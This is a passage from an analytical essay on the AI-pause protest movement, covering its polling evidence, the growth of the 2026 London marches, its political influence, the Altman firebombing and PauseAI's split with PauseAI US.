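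Meindertsma conceded only part of the argument. He said people were still concerned to some degree, and the risks were so high that he couldn't understand why politicians did so little. But Greenberg had just offered an explanation. The size of the danger is a reason for politicians to act, but they won't lose votes by ignoring it if their voters are thinking about something else. Meindertsma's better answer is that campaigners can make the issue more salient to voters, which is part of why he protests.

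The evidence from that period supports Greenberg. In AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI was the most important political issue for less than 1% of people. Even the AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". In early 2024 the institute reported in *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* that three-quarters of voters would choose a candidate who wanted to regulate AI over one who took a hands-off approach. That comparison leaves out everything else the candidates stand for, so it can't show that AI would change anyone's vote.

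Rethink Priorities likewise estimated that 72% of US adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. It also estimated that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked last of the five named threats, behind pandemics at 8%.

People could pick only one cause, so someone who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war would not have counted towards the 4%. The question about daily worry is better evidence. Most of those who didn't worry probably thought extinction from AI was unlikely, although their answers may seem to fit Meindertsma's idea that people accept the risk without internalising it. Only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and only 9% thought so for the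 next ten.

Existential risk came last in the American message tests, but one poll on PauseAI's list, by Ready Research, found that 64% of Australians wanted their government to focus on catastrophic outcomes from AI, compared with 25% for job losses and 5% for bias. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may well want their government to handle a danger they would rather not read about.

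### The polls and elections of 2026

Public opinion has stayed cautious in recent polls, which Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, collected in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. A Gallup poll from September 2025 is more informative because its question included a tradeoff. In that poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly.

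Ipsos and Gallup are established pollsters, but Public Citizen chose which of their results to include. Its summary went beyond those results in claiming that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", since people can want rules for a technology without opposing it. In the same Ipsos poll, 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advancement.

The poll that most challenges PauseAI's case comes from a pollster the group itself cites. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is very nearly the pause PauseAI wants. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concluded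 that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition.

The same voters agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. "Smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's", but the condition is much the same. Support for making developers wait therefore ranged from 82%, when voters were asked about it on its own, to 21%, when they could choose safety standards instead. If PauseAI tells politicians that voters prefer a pause to doing nothing, the politicians can reply that voters like standards better.

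Meindertsma has a good answer to that. The standards in the poll included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and he thinks nobody knows how to build guardrails that would hold for a superintelligence. If he is right, voters could choose an option that sounded as safe as a pause but required no delay. A pollster could test how much this matters by telling people that the guardrails might not work and asking them to choose again.

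An exit poll from the US midterm elections in November 2026 gave a better measure of salience than any of these questions. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, cites the NBC poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In 2023, less than 1% of people named AI as their most important issue, but the two figures aren't comparable because voters in the exit poll could call any number of things a major factor.

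Journalists disagreed about how much AI had affected the vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the wealthy. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and tech.

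The clearest votes were on data centres, where 40 of the 41 local ballot measures Gage counts went against the industry. People can oppose a data centre because of what it would do to their town, though some of those voters may fear superintelligence. So Greenberg's objection is now much weaker for AI in general, but Meindertsma's admission that people seldom talk about the risks PauseAI cares about most may still be true.

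Politicians have begun to use public opinion on AI much as he hoped, though to support a milder policy than his. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (December 2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that voters had backed guardrails on AI in the midterms and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

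## Why he protests in public and what the protests have done

Meindertsma protests mainly to get people talking about AI. He told Clearer Thinking that journalists cover protests and people share them on social media, which starts conversations and "can help shape the narrative". PauseAI expects this to lead politicians to act. Its *Theory of Change* argues that governments will negotiate a treaty only once the public knows about the danger and supports a pause, and politicians feel responsible for acting.

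Protests also bring in members, whether or not the press covers them. According to PauseAI's growth strategy, movements grow mostly through people meeting face to face, and although protesting is "scary and costly", courage spreads from one person to another. Meindertsma looks for places that make the reason for the protest clear, such as an AI company's headquarters, a parliament or the venue of a relevant event.

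### Seven people in Brussels

The first protest, in May 2023, went almost exactly to plan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak in Brussels. Meindertsma told a journalist there that PauseAI would protest at the venue, and that this would probably be the world's first protest against AI as an existential threat. Seven people came. They talked to the journalist about AI safety for half an hour, and Politico published an article on the "rag-tag group". Meindertsma thought it described them fairly, as worried people with no experience of protesting.

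Seven protesters got half an hour with a Politico reporter, which is a very good result because many EU politicians and officials read Politico. But Altman was visiting, the reporter had been personally invited, and the protest was something new to write about. Later protesters could also invite reporters and choose an event with a famous speaker, but their protest wouldn't be the first. Meindertsma's account ends with the article, and he didn't claim that it changed any politician's mind.

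### When protests stopped being news

Meindertsma probably recorded the podcast, which came out in April 2024, around the end of 2023, since he mentioned that the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was about nine months old. By then PauseAI had protested in several European countries and the United States, never with more than about 20 people. He said passers-by were mostly friendly, and that the press had covered the first protests well but the later ones "weren't covered, basically, at all".

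Meindertsma had worried that the story of people wanting to pause AI would become boring, so PauseAI put more effort into recruiting members. He now called protests a small part of its work. He also noticed that journalists keep an emotional distance from what they hear, which he thought they needed to stay sane. If he is right, even good coverage may convey the argument without the feeling he thinks people lack.

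PauseAI still tells members in its *Theory of Change* that even small protests can get "very good media coverage" because the subject is relatively new. Meindertsma's experience suggests that this stopped being true within months. Volunteers who expect reporters and find none may well give up, so PauseAI would do better to promise them new members and practice.

### From two people to a thousand

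PauseAI's protests became news again in London, where they had started even smaller than in Brussels. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalled the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. A fellow campaigner organised it, and only Miller showed up. By spring 2025, the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller's review of its work.

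On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI's (2026) announcement that day. They wanted the heads of the AI companies to publicly back a pause. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The review lists coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. The march's size gave reporters something new to write about, just as the Brussels protest had because it was the first.

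Supporters of PauseAI and its co-organiser Pull the Plug came in equal numbers, so PauseAI probably brought no more than about 150 people. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, describes his mixed feelings about marching. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants companies to stop making their models smarter, but this was his first protest. He is otherwise optimistic about AI and thinks some common complaints, such as those about its water use, are dumb. Getting a convinced but inactive person to march is useful to a movement, but the march also put him alongside people whose other complaints he rejects.

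Nine months later, on 21 November, about 1,000 people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, where the prime minister lives and works. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that PauseAI UK organised the march and that most of the marchers were young.

The review had estimated, very roughly, that attendance doubles every seven months. At that rate, the February march of 300 people would have grown to about 710 by November, so the November turnout beat the trend. The review also describes a hypothetical march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open talks on a pause. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* pointed out that very capable AI might arrive by February 2029, long before attendance reached a million. Starting from either march, the trend gives between 10,000 and 15,000 people by then and doesn't reach a million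 until 2032.

According to the review, a serious AI accident would bring people out to protest much faster. Something like this happened on a small scale in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from researchers about extinction. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks" and credited Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had drawn attention to how many AI researchers fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

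In 2023 Meindertsma hoped that protests would put AI in the news, but by September 2026 news about AI was drawing people to the protests. When campaigners went to Downing Street that month, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described them as taking a scientists' warning to the government. The warning had come from a researcher at Anthropic. PauseAI UK had expected this. In its review, the group says that progress in AI will drive most of the group's growth, and that other organisations are better placed to persuade the public. It sees its own job as giving people who are already worried something to join.

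Fournes also planned around the news. He urged people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians, protest and speak out, because such a chance might not come again. Only a group that already has members, stewards and press contacts can use a moment like that, which is a better reason for the years of tiny protests than the coverage they got.

### What changed in politics

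In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a pause, which was part of what the February marchers had asked for. The march is unlikely to have prompted his statement, because he made it more than six months later, amid that month's alarming news.

PauseAI UK has a better claim to have influenced Google DeepMind. PauseAI protested outside the company's London office in June 2025, accusing it of breaking its safety commitments. In August PauseAI UK made the same complaint in an open letter signed by more than 60 British politicians. DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

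DeepMind may have intended to do this anyway. If outside pressure helped, the politicians' signatures probably mattered more than the crowd. But protesting may have helped the group find the volunteers who collected those signatures. PauseAI UK also proposed and helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, at which several of the signatories spoke.

Ministers have done less. Foot reported that on the day of the September protest, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said ministers should take seriously the warnings from people who build AI. She was speaking at a trade union congress in Brighton, not to the protesters in London. In October, Britain still had no law specifically about AI, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by CiudadCCS.

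Fournes has conceded that governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure, but he argues that such decisions don't last, because another leader can reverse them just as quickly. He says AI companies will always lobby for themselves, whereas someone has to organise the public. Da Rui and Fournes call this work badly neglected. The argument explains why a lasting treaty would need voters behind it, but there are ways to organise voters other than protest, and some of PauseAI UK's best results came from writing to politicians.

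### Whether small protests put people off

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think its early protests did harm. In 2025 one of them argued online that most people would first hear about the risk of extinction from AI through a handful of protesters, take it for a fringe concern and be harder to persuade afterwards. He thought campaigners should inform the public before protesting. He added that AI companies would be eager to link protesters with vandals or with the Unabomber, who killed people with letter bombs in a campaign against technology.

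An American organiser replied that he had no evidence of such a backlash, and that small protests are the only way to get big ones. The second claim is too strong. Another participant remembered large protests against an American internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, neither of which began with months of small ones. Defenders of PauseAI answered that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on a long history of environmental campaigning in the region. They added that Germany had mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 because it already had a strong environmental movement.

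These examples support building an organisation, but they don't show that regular small protests are the way to do it. The organiser said attendance in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40, though PauseAI's American branch was protesting in more cities. Attendance grew in London but not in San Francisco, so persistence alone is not enough to make protests grow.

Neither side could cite a study of protests like these. The organiser admitted that there was no good dataset, and that even famous campaigns involve too many other causes to prove what protest achieved. A volunteer who had handed out flyers said that the most sceptical people at first were those who thought the volunteers were promoting AI, and that the strongest pushback came from people who believed social change is impossible. The volunteer also said that between a quarter and half of people were open to talking about extinction.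 This fits Meindertsma's memory of friendly passers-by, but people who think a protester is a crank tend to keep walking, so volunteers would seldom hear from them.

### Keeping a crowd to one demand

A large movement might also drift from its founders' aim or be taken over by a political party. Fournes replies that PauseAI protects itself by organising around one precise demand, which is also its name. A politician who wanted to use the movement for something else would have to explain away the word "pause".

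He was less precise at the February march. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes his speech outside Google DeepMind, in which he said the marchers had different concerns, from safety to labour and art, but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". That slogan was looser than PauseAI's demand, which kept the coalition together but also meant a government could satisfy it with a few extra safety tests.

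By the end of the year the two wings were marching separately. Two weeks after PauseAI UK's November march, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that they wanted AI regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres. PauseAI's march drew more people and had a clearer demand, so PauseAI doesn't seem to have needed the coalition to grow. Separate marches also mean that someone like philh doesn't have to march behind a slogan he disagrees with.

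### Chants, violence and the break with PauseAI US

PauseAI has had more trouble with what protesters say about individuals. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected to chants that Anthropic "sucks" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are reckless. Someone replied that "reckless" is tame for a protest, and compared it with a placard accusing a university of funding genocide. That is a fair point about manners, but PauseAI wants the companies' leaders to support a pause, and these leaders may find it harder to change their minds in front of a crowd that has been chanting their names.

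The critic's fear that people would link protest with terrorism became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the suspect was a 20-year-old man and that the attack led to questions for PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI.

PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemns the attacks on Altman and his home as morally wrong. It acknowledges that some frightened people have lost faith in democracy and offers them peaceful campaigning as a source of hope. It also says that PauseAI's supporters are "not so-called doomers", a word Meindertsma used to describe himself in 2023.

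This is the same cure he offers for powerlessness, now also meant to prevent violence. It may work for people who join and find company. But PauseAI also tells the public that a few companies may soon kill everyone, and it can't choose who hears that. Its rule about stressing uncertainty matters here, because people who think disaster is certain are more likely to feel they have nothing to lose.

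Later in 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement from the leaders of PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore heads. Its stated reasons mainly concerned public language about individuals. In an email to supporters, PauseAI wrote that attacking people's character goes against its commitment to nonviolence, and that a movement can't win by vilifying people it is trying to bring to the table. It also objected to a movement that runs on personal drama and shaming.

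The email contained few examples, but commenters supplied some. Elmore had argued that AI developers who plead that they broke no law would be repeating a defence Nazi leaders used at the Nuremberg trials. A commenter who was not persuaded said she defended her approach by arguing that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. But one British commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because of her approach.

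PauseAI had good reason to separate itself from her language, but it defended the decision badly. Harsh words about someone's character aren't violence, and a campaigner who says that a company's head broke a promise is already judging his character. Some commenters asked why PauseAI wanted AI companies included in the discussion at all, when Meindertsma complains that a small group is deciding everyone's future. Others suspected that the real reason was money, because some large funders disliked PauseAI US.

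Having both groups may also help, because a harsh group can make a moderate one look reasonable by comparison. Scholars of protest call this the radical flank effect. But the public has to be able to tell the groups apart, and these two have almost the same name. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had already warned PauseAI that whatever one group did would reflect on the other. An email to supporters won't prevent that among strangers who see the name on a placard.

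Fournes sent the email as chief executive. One commenter wrote that Meindertsma, unlike Elmore, thinks focusing on people's character is unproductive, but did not quote him or say that he had any part in the decision.
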